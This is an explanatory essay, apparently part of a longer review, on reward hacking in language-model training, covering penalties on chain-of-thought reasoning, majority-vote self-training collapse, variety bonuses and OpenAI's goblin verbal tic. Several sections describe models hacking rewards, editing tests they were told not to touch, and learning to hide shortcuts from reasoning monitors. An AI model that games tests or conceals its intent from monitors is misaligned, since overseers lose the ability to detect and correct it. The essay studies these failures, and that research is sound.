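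Heath began to test less reliable overseers in the grid task by training two simple classifiers, one to predict whether an action would lead to the intended behaviour and the other whether it would lead to the hack. The difference between their predictions served as the approval. The best such run showed no hacking, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% with DeepMind's ideal approval. The run was also far shorter, at 1,536 training steps instead of about a million. A policy that usually fails at the task has little opportunity to hack it, so the absence of hacking is weak evidence that learned approval is safe.

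## Penalising what a model writes in its reasoning

Many models now write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer or act. When a model takes a shortcut to a reward, the shortcut often appears in this reasoning, so a developer might have a judge read it and penalise the model for each shortcut it finds. Google applied such a penalty by accident and later measured its effect.

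### The accident at Google

Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also fell on the model's written reasoning. The details are in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and did not contribute to any production model. On the forum LessWrong, Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quoted the main measurements:

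| Measure | Change over the run |
|---|---|
| Words related to hacking in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Features of the solutions associated with hacking | Up 26% |
| Share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention | Up from 11.2% to 36.4% |

The 61% is a fall in how often certain words appeared, which is not the same as a fall in the number of hacks. Taken alone, it would suggest that the penalty had worked very well. The rise in the share of unmentioned hacks is also ambiguous by itself, because a share can rise when the total shrinks. Suppose the model began with 100 hacks, 11.2 of them unmentioned. At least three outcomes would fit a final share of 36.4%:

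| Outcome | Mentioned | Unmentioned | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training | 88.8 | 11.2 | 100 |
| Unmentioned hacks stay level, mentioned ones fall | 19.6 | 11.2 | 30.8 |
| Total stays level | 63.6 | 36.4 | 100 |
| Total rises by 26% | 80.1 | 45.9 | 126 |

In the first of these outcomes, the penalty removes more than two thirds of all hacking. In the last, unmentioned hacks quadruple while mentioned ones fall by only a tenth. Google's figure for the solutions suggests the last outcome, although it counts hacks indirectly, through features associated with hacking. The words probably fell much further than the mentioned hacks because the model discussed each hack more briefly in its reasoning.

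Google also looked at a comparable run without "thought visibility", which presumably means that the grader could no longer see the reasoning. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, so the penalty on the reasoning probably caused the fall. The comparison does not show that the penalty also caused the 26% rise, since hacking often increases during training anyway. The comparison also covers only one pair of small runs.

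Dragan and Popa give the accident as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. OpenAI had reported a similar result in March 2025 in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, by Baker, Huizinga and colleagues. Penalising suspicious reasoning helped at first but eventually produced models that hid their intent and still hacked.

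### Why the hack outlasts its description

The model still earns the reward for passing the tests no matter how it passes them, and the penalty depends only on what the reasoning mentions. The table shows four rollouts for one programming task. Passing the tests earns a reward of 1, the penalty is also 1, and the advantages are in brackets.

| Rollout | No penalty | Penalty for mentioning the hack | Penalty for the hack itself |
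|---|---|---|---|
| Hack, mentioned | 1 (+0.25) | 0 (−0.50) | 0 (−0.25) |
| Hack, not mentioned | 1 (+0.25) | 1 (+0.50) | 0 (−0.25) |
| Honest program that passes | 1 (+0.25) | 1 (+0.50) | 1 (+0.75) |
| Honest program that fails | 0 (−0.75) | 0 (−0.50) | 0 (−0.25) |

Penalising the mention doubles the advantage of the unmentioned hack and leaves it equal to the honest program's. If the task were too hard for any honest program to pass, the unmentioned hack would be the only rollout with a positive advantage. None of this requires the model to intend deception. Some rollouts happen to use the shortcut without mentioning it, they receive more reward, and the update makes similar rollouts more likely.

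The same arithmetic can explain why a penalty might help early in training. At the start of Google's run, the model mentioned about 89 of every 100 hacks in its reasoning, so a penalty on mentions would have applied to most of them. By the end, it would have applied to about 64 of every 100. A developer who stopped early might see a real improvement, but would need another way to count hacks to know when to stop.

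Penalising the hack itself avoids the problem but requires a check that does not rely on the reasoning. In Baker and colleagues' experiments on penalties, the model could edit the tests, although it was instructed not to. A program then restored the original tests, ran them again, and counted a solution as cheating if the solution had passed the altered tests but failed any of the original ones. This check can miss cheating too. For example, a solution that simply contains the expected answers also passes the original tests.

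### When the result depends on the text

The Google run may not count against step graders, even though they also lower the reward for things a model writes in its working, because a proof usually needs each of its lines. To prove that the sum of two odd numbers is even, a solution might write the numbers as 2a + 1 and 2b + 1 and add them to get 2(a + b + 1). If the grader marks down a mistake in the addition and the policy learns to leave the addition out, the proof has a gap, which the grader can also mark down. The policy can recover the marks only with a valid step or one that the grader mistakes for valid.

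Removing a remark about a shortcut leaves the program unchanged, and it still passes the same tests. Before penalising a piece of text, a developer can therefore ask whether the model could produce the same result without it. If so, the simplest change that avoids the penalty in training is to drop the text and keep the result.

Some hacks fall in between, because a model may be unable to carry out a complicated one without first writing out a plan. Google DeepMind's safety team makes this point more generally in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*. The team accepts that written reasoning is often unfaithful, meaning it misdescribes how the model reached its answer, but says this tends to happen on easy tasks, where the model does not need the reasoning. On hard tasks the model does need it, so the text should be informative.

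By that logic, penalising a model for writing out its plan might prevent a complicated hack, but penalising it for mentioning an easy one would remove only the mention. Easy hacks are common. In a training run of what was then OpenAI's most advanced model, two hacks that Baker and colleagues describe as simple spread to nearly every task.

### A reward for keeping to one language

DeepSeek applied a much milder kind of pressure to its models' reasoning. Its R1-Zero model, trained with verified rewards, often mixed Chinese and English in the same solution, which made the reasoning hard to read. For its successor, R1, the company therefore added a language-consistency reward:

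language reward = words of the reasoning in the target language / all words of the reasoning

If 800 of 1,000 words are in the target language, the language reward is 0.8. The trainer adds this to the main reward. With a main reward of 1 for a right answer, the totals look like this:

| Response | Main reward | Language reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, one language throughout | 1 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
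| Right, 80% in the target language | 1 | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| Wrong, one language throughout | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Since the ratio cannot exceed 1, a wrong answer in perfect English never scores higher than a right one in mixed languages. Padding a response with English also adds little. Another 1,000 English words would raise the second response's ratio from 0.8 to 0.9, and no amount of padding could add more than 0.2. By contrast, the sum of step scores that Gao and colleagues tested had no upper limit.

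More importantly, unlike Google's penalty, this reward ignores what the reasoning is about. An English sentence that mentions a shortcut scores as well as one about an honest method, so the reward doesn't train the policy to stop mentioning shortcuts. If anything, it helps a human reader who knows only one of the languages.

*DeepSeek-R1* reports an experiment in which a 7-billion-parameter model increasingly mixed languages without the language-consistency reward and kept to one language with it. Results on a mathematics benchmark were about the same with and without the reward, but those on a coding benchmark were slightly worse with it. DeepSeek accepted the lower coding results because people prefer readable reasoning.

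The company did, however, put some training pressure on the content of the reasoning. In R1's training on general conversation, the reward model for helpfulness scored only the final summary, to avoid interfering with the reasoning, but the reward model for harmlessness scored the whole response, including the reasoning. A harmful remark in the reasoning could therefore lower the policy's reward even if the summary was harmless. Google now avoids this arrangement.

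### The dispute over scoring reasoning

Researchers at Google and OpenAI want to avoid putting strong training pressure on a model's reasoning because the reasoning is useful evidence. To measure how useful it is, Baker and colleagues asked GPT-4o, a weaker model than the one in training, to look for hacking. They then checked its verdicts against a text search that could reliably find the two widespread hacks.

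| What GPT-4o could read | Share of the first hack found | Share of the second hack found | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions and final output | 40% | 80% | 60% |
| Reasoning, actions and final output | 93% | 97% | 95% |

Reading the reasoning made the flags only slightly less accurate. About 77% of the flagged cases were instances of the two hacks, compared with 81% without the reasoning, and some of the others may have been different hacks that the text search did not cover. The result is weaker evidence about rare hacks, because the researchers had no reliable count of them.

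Developers can make better use of this evidence by fixing the training tasks than by penalising the text. OpenAI's team used the monitor during training to find the bugs in the tasks that made the hacks possible. After the team fixed those bugs, the hacking rate fell sharply. This approach removes the reward for the hack while keeping the reasoning out of the reward. Baker and colleagues admit that even this might exert slight pressure, since fixing only what the monitor finds could favour hacks that it misses, but they had seen no evidence of this.

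Baker and colleagues use the term "monitorability tax" for what developers give up by not training on a model's reasoning. Developers have commercial reasons to train on it, because long reasoning is expensive and a company that shows it to users will want it to follow the same rules as the answer. Baker and colleagues suggest that another model could write a summary for users, so that the original reasoning need not be trained to follow those rules. They have no equally easy substitute for the savings from shorter reasoning or the gains in ability that scoring can bring, and conclude that developers may have to accept a slightly weaker or more expensive model.

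By contrast, Fan and colleagues' coding method, ReCode, rewards good reasoning in programs that pass their tests. They argue that passing tests cannot distinguish good reasoning from bad, and that a policy that learns from the better reasoning should write better programs. ReCode's gain on coding benchmarks would be a lot to give up for the sake of monitoring.

ReCode counts the reasoning score only when the program passes the tests, but this does not keep the reasoning reliable as evidence of how the program works. Suppose two programs pass by the same hack. The reasoning for one admits the shortcut and scores 0.2, while the reasoning for the other describes a sound method that the program does not use and scores 0.8. With 1 point for passing, the totals are 1.2 and 1.8, so training favours the misleading account. ReCode's formula has no term for whether the program does what the reasoning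 describes. This omission matters a great deal when the tests are easy to cheat, but little otherwise.

Arunkumar and colleagues offer better support for grading, because the exact score they used to improve their policy's explanations measured whether the explanations were true. A grader with that much information about a model's behaviour would have no reason to penalise an accurate mention of a shortcut. DeepSeekMath-V2's reward for self-assessment can also encourage a model to admit an error, whereas Google's accidental penalty discouraged such admissions.

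Such scores are hard to build for general reasoning. Arunkumar and colleagues could compute theirs only because they knew the whole program that made the decisions, and the proof writer is rewarded for honesty only when the verifier is right. If a developer cannot independently find out what the model did, a grader of its reasoning can judge only how the model's account reads. Google's policy seems safer in that case. The objection to grading is much weaker when the reasoning is itself the product, as with a proof, because there is no separate behaviour for it to misdescribe.

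Reasoning may not stay informative even when it is kept out of the reward. Habits learned in the final answers can spread into the reasoning, and 11.2% of hacks went unmentioned even at the start of Google's run. Models also differ in how well they can control what they write in their reasoning when told to. According to Cheng, Gemini 3.1 Pro has more of this control than any other current model, but nobody knew this at its release because the benchmark that measures it did not yet exist.

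## Rewarding agreement, and checking that answers vary

Most of the rewards described so far require an answer key, a trained grader or human judgement. A developer without these can reward a model for giving the same answer across repeated attempts at a question. When a model attempts a mathematics problem many times, its most common answer is right more often than a single attempt, so agreement is some evidence of correctness. But a model can also reach complete agreement by giving the same answer to every question.

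### A vote among the model's own answers

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, used this kind of reward to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B. For each update, the policy wrote 32 solutions to each of 16 problems. A program extracted the final answers, treated the most common answer to each problem as the correct one, and scored every solution against it:

reward = 1 if the solution's answer is the most common one, otherwise 0

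Solutions without a readable final answer did not count in the vote, and the trainer dropped any problem for which none of the 32 solutions had a readable answer. The rest was ordinary reinforcement learning with a small KL penalty. The trainer already needs a group of solutions for each problem, so the vote takes no extra compute.

This reward is identical to a verified reward when the most common answer is right, but it favours solutions with that answer even when it is wrong. Suppose 20 of the 32 solutions reach the same wrong answer and the other 12 are right. The average reward is 20/32, or 0.625, so each wrong solution has an advantage of +0.375 and each right one has an advantage of −0.625.

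### Early gains and a sudden collapse

Shafayat and colleagues ran the method on three sets of problems: 12,000 from MATH, 919 from the AIME contests of 1983 to 2023, and 17,398 from DAPO, a harder collection mainly from a website where students train for contests. They tested the policy on other contest problems. With the MATH and AIME sets, voting worked about as well as training on the true answers. With all three sets, peak accuracy was about twice the starting model's.

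On DAPO, accuracy at first rose as fast as it did with true answers. It peaked after 400 to 600 updates, at about 75% of the level that training on true answers eventually reached, and then fell sharply. A larger model, Qwen3-14B-Base, also collapsed on DAPO. Training on MATH for more than two passes through the problems ended in collapse too.

The reward jumped just as accuracy fell, so someone watching only the reward would have thought the run was going well. The KL divergence from the starting model also rose sharply then. After 1,200 updates, the policy answered every problem with near-random text and a final answer of 1. For example, its entire response to a question about perfect squares below 2023 was the word "espionage", a dash and a boxed 1.

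The result looks much like the stock sentence that a step grader rewarded, but the cause is different. The step grader was a learned model that scored the sentence wrongly, while the program here counted the votes correctly. As Shafayat and colleagues point out, giving the same response to every question is an optimal policy for this reward. The reward also depends only on the final answer, which probably explains why the rest of the text could turn into noise.

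A policy can also collapse while its reasoning stays readable. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, trained several small models with majority votes. One of them, Qwen2.5-3B, improved on science questions, then collapsed after about 500 updates. At update 846, the policy correctly calculated that preparing a sugar solution of a given concentration with 100 g of water takes 68.4 g of sugar, but gave 0 as its final answer. Asked for the top speed of a wheel, it derived the right formula and again answered 0. Both responses earned the full reward because every other rollout had also answered 0.

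Several of the output checks discussed earlier would miss this fault, because the reasoning is relevant, plausible and different for each question, and the response has the required final answer. A check can catch it only by comparing the answer with the reasoning above it, or with the answers to other questions.

The risk depends heavily on the model. Among the models that Rahman and colleagues tested, only those with extra mathematical training kept their gains under majority voting. Meta's Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct became worse at mathematics while its reward rose. The researchers also tried rewarding self-certainty, which is higher when the model is more confident about each next token. This reward led to collapse in every setting.

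### Comparing answers across questions

The vote compares a model's answers to one question at a time, so it cannot distinguish a model that is always right from one that gives the same answer to every question. Suppose two models answer four questions 32 times each, and the true answers are 12, 7, 30 and 5. One model is always right and the other always answers 1.

Entropy measures how spread out the answers are. If p is the share of all the answers that a particular answer makes up, then:

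entropy = −(sum over the different answers of p × log₂ p)

For the correct model, each of the four answers has a share of 1/4. Since log₂(1/4) is −2, each contributes 0.5 bits, and the entropy is 2 bits. For the collapsed model, one answer has a share of 1, and log₂(1) is 0, so the entropy is 0 bits.

| Measure | Correct model | Collapsed model |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to the four questions | 12, 7, 30, 5 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
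| Agreement within each question | 100% | 100% |
| Average reward from the vote | 1 | 1 |
| Entropy within each question | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Entropy across the questions | 2 bits | 0 bits |

The check is misleading when the correct answers are alike. The answers to four yes-or-no questions have an entropy of at most 1 bit, and if the correct answer to all four is yes, a perfect model gets 0 bits and looks collapsed. The number of questions also limits entropy, so 16 questions with 16 different answers give only 4 bits. No fixed threshold suits every task, but a developer can compare the policy with its starting model on the same questions and read some outputs if the entropy has fallen a lot.

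Answers can have high entropy across questions and still be wrong. A policy could learn to answer with the first number in each question. Its repeated answers to any one question would all agree, earning the full reward, and its answers would still vary across questions. Only a comparison with some true answers would reveal the problem.

Like other batch checks, the entropy of answers across questions is more useful as a warning than as part of the reward, because a penalty that is the same for every answer in the batch cancels out when advantages are computed.

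### Checked labels, fixed labels and easier problems

Shafayat and colleagues tried three remedies, the simplest of which is to stop training early. They set aside 1% of DAPO, about 174 problems, with their true answers, and stopped training when accuracy on those problems peaked. Accuracy on the other test sets peaked at nearly the same update, so the small sample was a good guide to when to stop. This check would also catch a policy that copies the first number in the question. Early stopping keeps the best version of the policy but cannot improve it further, and it still requires some questions with known answers.

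Another remedy is to take the votes before training begins and use the starting model's most common answer to each problem as the label for the whole run. A policy that answers 1 to everything then earns a reward only on problems where the label is 1. Training with fixed labels was much more stable than training with fresh votes, and about as accurate. But if the starting model's most common answer was wrong, the label stays wrong however much the policy improves.

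The third remedy is to train on the easiest third of the problems. Shafayat and colleagues selected these either by how often the starting model was right, which requires true answers, or by how often its answers matched its most common answer, which can be measured without them. With either selection, the policy did not collapse over three passes through the problems, and its accuracy was comparable to that of a policy trained on all of DAPO with true answers.

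Easy problems are safer, probably because a rare stock answer can win the vote only where no other answer is common. On a hard problem, the most common answer among 32 attempts may have only four votes. If those four are a stock answer, each has an advantage of +0.875, and every other attempt gets −0.125. On an easy problem where 28 attempts agree, a stock answer gets −0.875. Shafayat and colleagues similarly suggest that, on hard problems, becoming consistent is easier for the policy than learning the task.

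The reward on the easy problems quickly settled at around 0.9, which left the policy little to learn from. They caution that this may be why the policy did not learn to hack, and that longer training could still cause a collapse.

Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, tried to improve the reward itself. They note that answering 0 to every mathematics problem would fool a majority vote, and propose a method called CoVo that also uses the reasoning. After each step of a solution, it measures how likely the policy is to give each of the answers that its various attempts reached. Two quantities summarise the result:

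consistency = share of steps after which the solution's own answer is the most likely

volatility = position of the last step after which another answer is more likely, as a share of the solution's length

In the solutions they examined, right answers tended to have high consistency and low volatility, and wrong ones tended to waver for longer. The reward therefore favours groups of solutions that head steadily towards their answer. On a 500-problem MATH test, CoVo brought Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to 68.2%, two problems ahead of majority voting (67.8%), while GRPO with true answers reached 67.4%.

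CoVo does not remove the incentive to collapse, however. If every attempt ends in 0, then 0 is the only candidate, so it is the most likely answer after every step. Consistency is then 1 and volatility is 0, which gives the collapsed policy the highest possible score for its reasoning. Zhang and colleagues set such cases aside because identical answers give the policy nothing to learn from. This is true once a policy has collapsed, but it does not prevent the collapse.

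### When wrong votes cancel out

Voting works surprisingly well given how often the majority is wrong on difficult problems. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, attribute this to the way each update adds together contributions from a whole batch of problems. In their measurements, a problem's own contribution accounted for less than 1% of the resulting change in the policy's output on that problem. A wrong label therefore does little harm unless many other wrong labels push the policy in the same direction.

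We can picture each error as an arrow of length 1. The sum of 100 arrows has a length of about 10, the square root of 100, if their directions are unrelated, and 100 if they all point the same way. The contributions of correct labels partly share a direction, so in a batch four times as large their sum is up to four times as long, while the sum of unrelated errors is about twice as long.

Wilson and colleagues compared the update from majority votes with the update from true answers on five models. They estimated the cosine between the two updates for very large batches. A cosine of 1 means the updates point in the same direction, 0 means their directions are unrelated, and −1 means they are opposite. The estimates ranged from 0.997 to 1.013, and none differed from 1 by more than the margin of error. A true cosine cannot exceed 1, but an estimate can. They also corrupted the true labels,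 either at random or by a shared rule that favoured short responses. The table gives the results for one model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base.

| Reward | Responses with a wrong reward | Cosine with the true update |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 0.997 |
| True labels, about 20% flipped at random | 20.4% | 1.011 |
| True labels, about 20% flipped by response length | 20.4% | 0.287 |
| True labels, about 30% flipped by response length | 31.4% | −0.129 |

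Random flips left the direction of the update intact, but the same number of length-based flips nearly destroyed it. With more length-based flips, the update pointed slightly away from the true one. The other four models showed the same contrast between random and length-based flips.

This also explains how training on some problems can correct the majority on others. The starting model's majority answer was wrong on 66 of the 134 hardest problems in a standard test set. After 20 updates with majority votes, the majority answer was right on 13 of those 66, although the model had not trained on them. Drawing new samples from the unchanged model would correct about a third as many.

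By the same reasoning, a stock answer is about the worst kind of error. Once the answer 1 starts to win votes on many hard problems, the wrong labels all push the policy towards the same response, and a larger batch does not cancel them. Wilson and colleagues did not observe this stage, because they analysed the first 20 updates and the decline on DAPO began after 400 to 600. Even over nine early updates, though, the errors accumulated slightly faster than unrelated errors would. After 20 updates, the majority answer was right on 77.2% of the 500 test problems with voting and 84.5% with true answers, up from 74.7% at the start, so matching the direction of each update was not enough to match the final result.

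They also found that fixed labels, taken from the frozen starting model, were nearly as accurate as fresh votes but produced much less of the useful update. Shafayat and colleagues, however, found similar final accuracy with fixed and fresh labels. The two studies used different models, and the first measured updates while the second measured accuracy after long training. Fixed labels are probably safer for a long run, but they may slow learning.

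### When variety itself earns a reward

If collapse is a loss of variety, rewarding variety directly seems a natural remedy. Such bonuses usually compare responses to the same prompt. Responses to an arithmetic problem should reach the same answer and differ only in method. Stories and suggestions should also differ in content, but ordinary training on quality alone tends to make them more alike, as when a model's stories keep returning to the same themes.

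Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses*, added a variety bonus to a verified reward for mathematics problems. The policy learned to answer the question correctly and then write random or irrelevant text. The correct answer earned the verified reward, and the extra text made the responses look different. They therefore replaced the verified reward with a reward model, even though the problems had known answers.

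A relevance check would not necessarily help here, because a judge that checks only whether the response answers the question can correctly answer yes. The judge would need to check whether every part of the response belongs.

The measure of variety also matters. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried using the share of four-word sequences in a response that appear in no other response to the prompt. On contest mathematics, the policy often raised this share by writing in another language or remarking on the problem's difficulty, neither of which requires a new solution method.

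They then trained a classifier to judge whether two solutions have the same meaning, and their method, DARLING, uses it to measure how varied the solutions are. The table gives their averages on four contest benchmarks for a 4-billion-parameter model.

| Training | One attempt | At least one of 128 attempts right |
|---|---|---|
| Verified reward only | 23.4% | 53.4% |
| With four-word variety | 22.5% | 54.5% |
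| With variety of meaning | 26.9% | 61.0% |

The four-word bonus slightly lowered accuracy on a single attempt. The bonus for variety of meaning raised both figures, which suggests that the policy found different ways to solve the problems.

### Capping, multiplying and setting a threshold

A developer can limit the bonus a response gets for being unusual by capping it, multiplying it by quality, or giving it only to responses above a quality threshold. The next table applies these rules to four invented responses, with scores from a grader that reads the whole response. The cap is 0.3 and the quality threshold is 0.7.

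| Response | Quality | Variety | Sum | Capped bonus | Product | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: good, common approach | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.18 | 1.1 |
| B: good, unusual approach | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 0.64 | 1.6 |
| C: nonsense | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.4 | 0.10 | 0.1 |
| D: right answer, then irrelevant text | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.27 | 0.3 |

Plain addition gives the nonsense response the same rank as A and ranks D above A. The cap and the threshold rank both good responses above both poor ones. The product ranks B first but still ranks D above A, because A is penalized so heavily for being common.

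None of these rules works if the quality score ignores the irrelevant text. With a verified reward, A, B and D would all have a quality of 1. D would then have the highest reward under the sum, the product and the threshold, and would tie with B under the cap. This is the hack that Chen and colleagues saw. The conditional rule that worked for programs, where the reasoning score counts only if all the tests pass, has the same weakness. It excludes wrong answers but not right answers with irrelevant text.

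Chen and colleagues' own method, DQO, has a capped bonus. A separate model turns each response into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, with a length of 1. For a group of k responses, the method puts the similarity of every pair into a table L and computes its determinant, which is the squared volume that the vectors span. With two responses of similarity s:

determinant = 1 × 1 − s × s = 1 − s²

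Unrelated responses have a determinant of 1 and identical ones have 0. The method uses the logarithm, which falls without limit as the determinant approaches 0, so nearly identical responses could overwhelm the quality score. To prevent this, Chen and colleagues add 1 to each entry on the table's diagonal, written as adding the identity matrix I. Each response then earns a bonus according to how much it adds to the rest of its group:

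bonus for response i = log [det(L + I) / det(L without i + I)]

In a group of four, the bonus is log(5/4), or 0.22, if all the responses are identical, and log(16/8), or 0.69, if they are all unrelated. A response can therefore gain at most about 0.47 by being different, before the developer applies a weight to the bonus. On a set of general instructions, doubling the weight from 1 to 2 made the responses more varied but lowered the average quality score from 5.92 to 5.42, below the 5.65 reached by training without the bonus.

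The determinant also avoids a weakness of average distance, which is that a bonus for it can favour two tight clusters over an even spread. For four suggestions on a line from 0 to 1, the average distance between pairs is 0.67 with two at each end, but only 0.56 when they are evenly spaced. Chen and colleagues saw this when they trained a model to recommend a city to visit. With the quality reward alone, the model kept recommending the same city. With average distance, two cities dominated its suggestions, and with the determinant it recommended the widest range.

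CoVo has a related safeguard in its exploration bonus, which rewards steps to which the policy assigns low probability. It subtracts a penalty so that a few extremely improbable tokens do not dominate the bonus. Without a limit like this, such a bonus could reward random words.

DARLING multiplies the quality of each response by its variety, which is the share of the other responses that differ from it in meaning. If two of four jokes about programming play on the word "bug", each of those two differs from two of the other three, so its variety is 2/3. The other two jokes have a variety of 1. If all four have a quality of 0.9, the "bug" jokes each receive a reward of 0.6 and the others 0.9.

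Multiplying a response's score by its variety has a drawback when the score comes from a preference reward model, because such scores have no natural zero. Suppose a common response scores 2 and has a variety of 1/3, while an unusual one scores 0.5 and has a variety of 1. The products are 0.67 and 0.5, so the common response has the higher product. Adding 1 to both scores would not change which response the model predicts people will prefer, but the products would become 1 and 1.5, and the unusual response would have the higher one.

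Li and colleagues compared the methods on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and included DivPO, an older method that uses a form of threshold. DivPO selects the high-quality responses, picks the most unusual of them, and trains the policy to prefer that one to the least unusual response.

| Training | Win rate on general instructions | Average number of distinct responses |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 31.9% | 5.28 |
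| Quality only | 48.7% | 2.08 |
| DivPO | 43.5% | 4.34 |
| Quality plus variety | 53.2% | 5.23 |
| Quality times variety (DARLING) | 55.2% | 5.49 |

Training on quality alone more than halved the number of distinct responses, and all three bonuses prevented most or all of that loss. Multiplying the two scores did only slightly better than adding them, after the researchers put them on the same scale, and the two methods did equally well on a separate creative-writing test. DivPO's lower win rate is weak evidence against thresholds, because DivPO also uses a different training algorithm.

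One example from Li and colleagues shows how hard it is to judge whether added variety is useful. A user asks for one shop that sells leather wallets and says there is no need for the whole thought process. Before training, a 70-billion-parameter model answered "Amazon" all four times. After DARLING, it named three different shops in four attempts, each with a long justification the user had said was unnecessary. Two of the responses recommended the same shop for different reasons, and Li and colleagues count these as meaningfully distinct. The wider range of shops is a real improvement, but the long justifications also give the responses more room to differ.

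### Variety among answers that the reasoning supports

Rahman and colleagues tested whether varied responses indicate that a model is learning something general. They trained models on eight problems with verified rewards, then measured progress on other problems. In mathematics, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct came close to its maximum training reward after 55 updates, while Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B took 302. The Llama model's responses to the training problems remained more varied, but its accuracy on new problems rose by 10.8 percentage points, compared with 29.7 for the Qwen model.

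To measure variety, they sampled 16 responses to each problem and had GPT-4o group those that used the same approach. The score depends on how evenly the responses are spread over the groups:

variety = (effective number of approaches − 1) / (number of approaches − 1)

The effective number is e raised to the entropy of the groups, this time with natural logarithms. If the policy uses two approaches eight times each, the effective number is 2 and the score is 1. If it uses 16 approaches once each, the effective number is 16 and the score is still 1. The score therefore measures how evenly the policy uses its approaches, and a policy that uses only two can score as high as one that uses 16. This may partly explain why the score did not predict progress.

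Rahman and colleagues offer a different explanation, that the Llama model may have memorised the answers to the eight problems. They had OpenAI's o3 model judge whether each response's reasoning supported its final answer, whether or not the answer was right, and many of the Llama model's correct answers did not follow from its reasoning. When the researchers measured variety again, counting only responses whose reasoning fully supported the answer, the Llama model's advantage disappeared. In mathematics, science and a set of graph puzzles, the model with the most variety among supported responses also improved most on new problems.

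The share of supported answers was not enough by itself, because it was high for every model in science. The pattern comes from two or three models in each subject and a few problems, so it could partly reflect other differences between the models. A further experiment by Rahman and colleagues gives some support for the role of reasoning. They trained a Llama model on worked reasoning before reinforcement learning, and it improved even with majority votes as the reward, but the same model trained only on the final solutions to the same problems did not. Extra training on mathematical text made the gains larger.

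This measure would exclude the response that worked out 68.4 g and answered 0, because the reasoning does not support the answer. It would also exclude a boxed 1 after random words. But the researchers used the measure to study policies and did not train on it. If it were used as a reward, it would depend on how well the judge recognises whether reasoning supports an answer, and a policy could learn to write reasoning that only appears to lead to its answer.

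## Verbal habits that look harmless one answer at a time

A response made of random words followed by a boxed 1 is plainly wrong on its own. Training can also reward habits that are harmless in one answer and become a nuisance only when they turn up everywhere. In late 2025, for example, OpenAI's models began putting goblins in their metaphors, and the company later traced the habit to one of its rewards.

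### How goblins spread through ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) begins in November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1. Users complained that the model was oddly familiar in conversation, so the company began looking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include both words in the search. They found that "goblin" had become 175% more common in ChatGPT since the launch, and "gremlin" 52% more common. The increases did not alarm them, because an occasional "little goblin" does not harm an answer. OpenAI did not publish the absolute rates, which may have been very low.

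GPT-5.4 brought a larger rise a few months later, and this time the staff found where it was concentrated. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and one of the options, "Nerdy", came with instructions to be playful. Nerdy answers made up 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but contained 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". The average Nerdy answer therefore had about 78 times as many goblins as the average answer elsewhere:

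(66.7 / 2.5) ÷ (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78

The playful instructions explained only part of this. The researchers used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to compare responses from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with responses to the same task that had neither word. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style scored the responses with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets.

Methods such as GRPO also compare responses to the same task, so even a slight preference of this kind can affect training. Suppose a quarter of the responses in each group mention a creature and score 0.04 higher on average. The preference then gives those responses an average advantage of +0.03 and the others −0.01. Other differences between responses are much larger, but they vary from task to task, while the preference for creatures recurs on most tasks.

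The reward applied only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but mentions of creatures without those instructions rose by nearly the same proportion during training. OpenAI concludes that the habit transferred, and describes a loop that could have strengthened it. The reward makes creatures more common in the model's responses. Developers then reuse some of those responses for supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate given text, and this makes the model more likely to mention creatures.

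A search of the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 found many examples with goblins and gremlins. It also found other overused creatures, including raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were relevant. OpenAI reports no experiment that removed these examples and measured the effect, so the loop is plausible but not demonstrated. It is consistent with GPT-5.5 mentioning goblins and gremlins even more often than GPT-5.4, although OpenAI never released GPT-5.5 with the Nerdy personality.

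OpenAI withdrew the personality in mid-March 2026, and GPT-5.4 then mentioned creatures less often. The company also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 was already in training by then, so OpenAI added an instruction to Codex. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the instruction, which bans mentioning the six known creatures or any other animal unless clearly relevant. Such an instruction suppresses the habit in one product without changing the model's training.

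### Counting a habit across answers

An answer with a goblin metaphor can be relevant, plausible and well written, so a judge that reads one answer at a time would pass it. Measuring the variety of answers across questions would not help much either, since an explanation of tides and a recipe for soup are still very different texts when both mention goblins. The problem is how often the goblins appear, so detecting it requires counting them across many answers.

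Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Verbal tics in frontier language models*, define a tic as a recurring expression or pattern that has little to do with what the text needs at that point. Identifying one takes repeated observations in comparable contexts. They propose two measures:

incidence = responses that contain the pattern / all eligible responses

unwarranted incidence = responses with at least one needless use of it / all eligible responses

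A program can compute incidence, but measuring unwarranted incidence requires a reader who understands the context. The frogs in OpenAI's data would have a high incidence and a low unwarranted incidence. Wu and colleagues also advise reporting response length, because a longer response is more likely to contain any given pattern.

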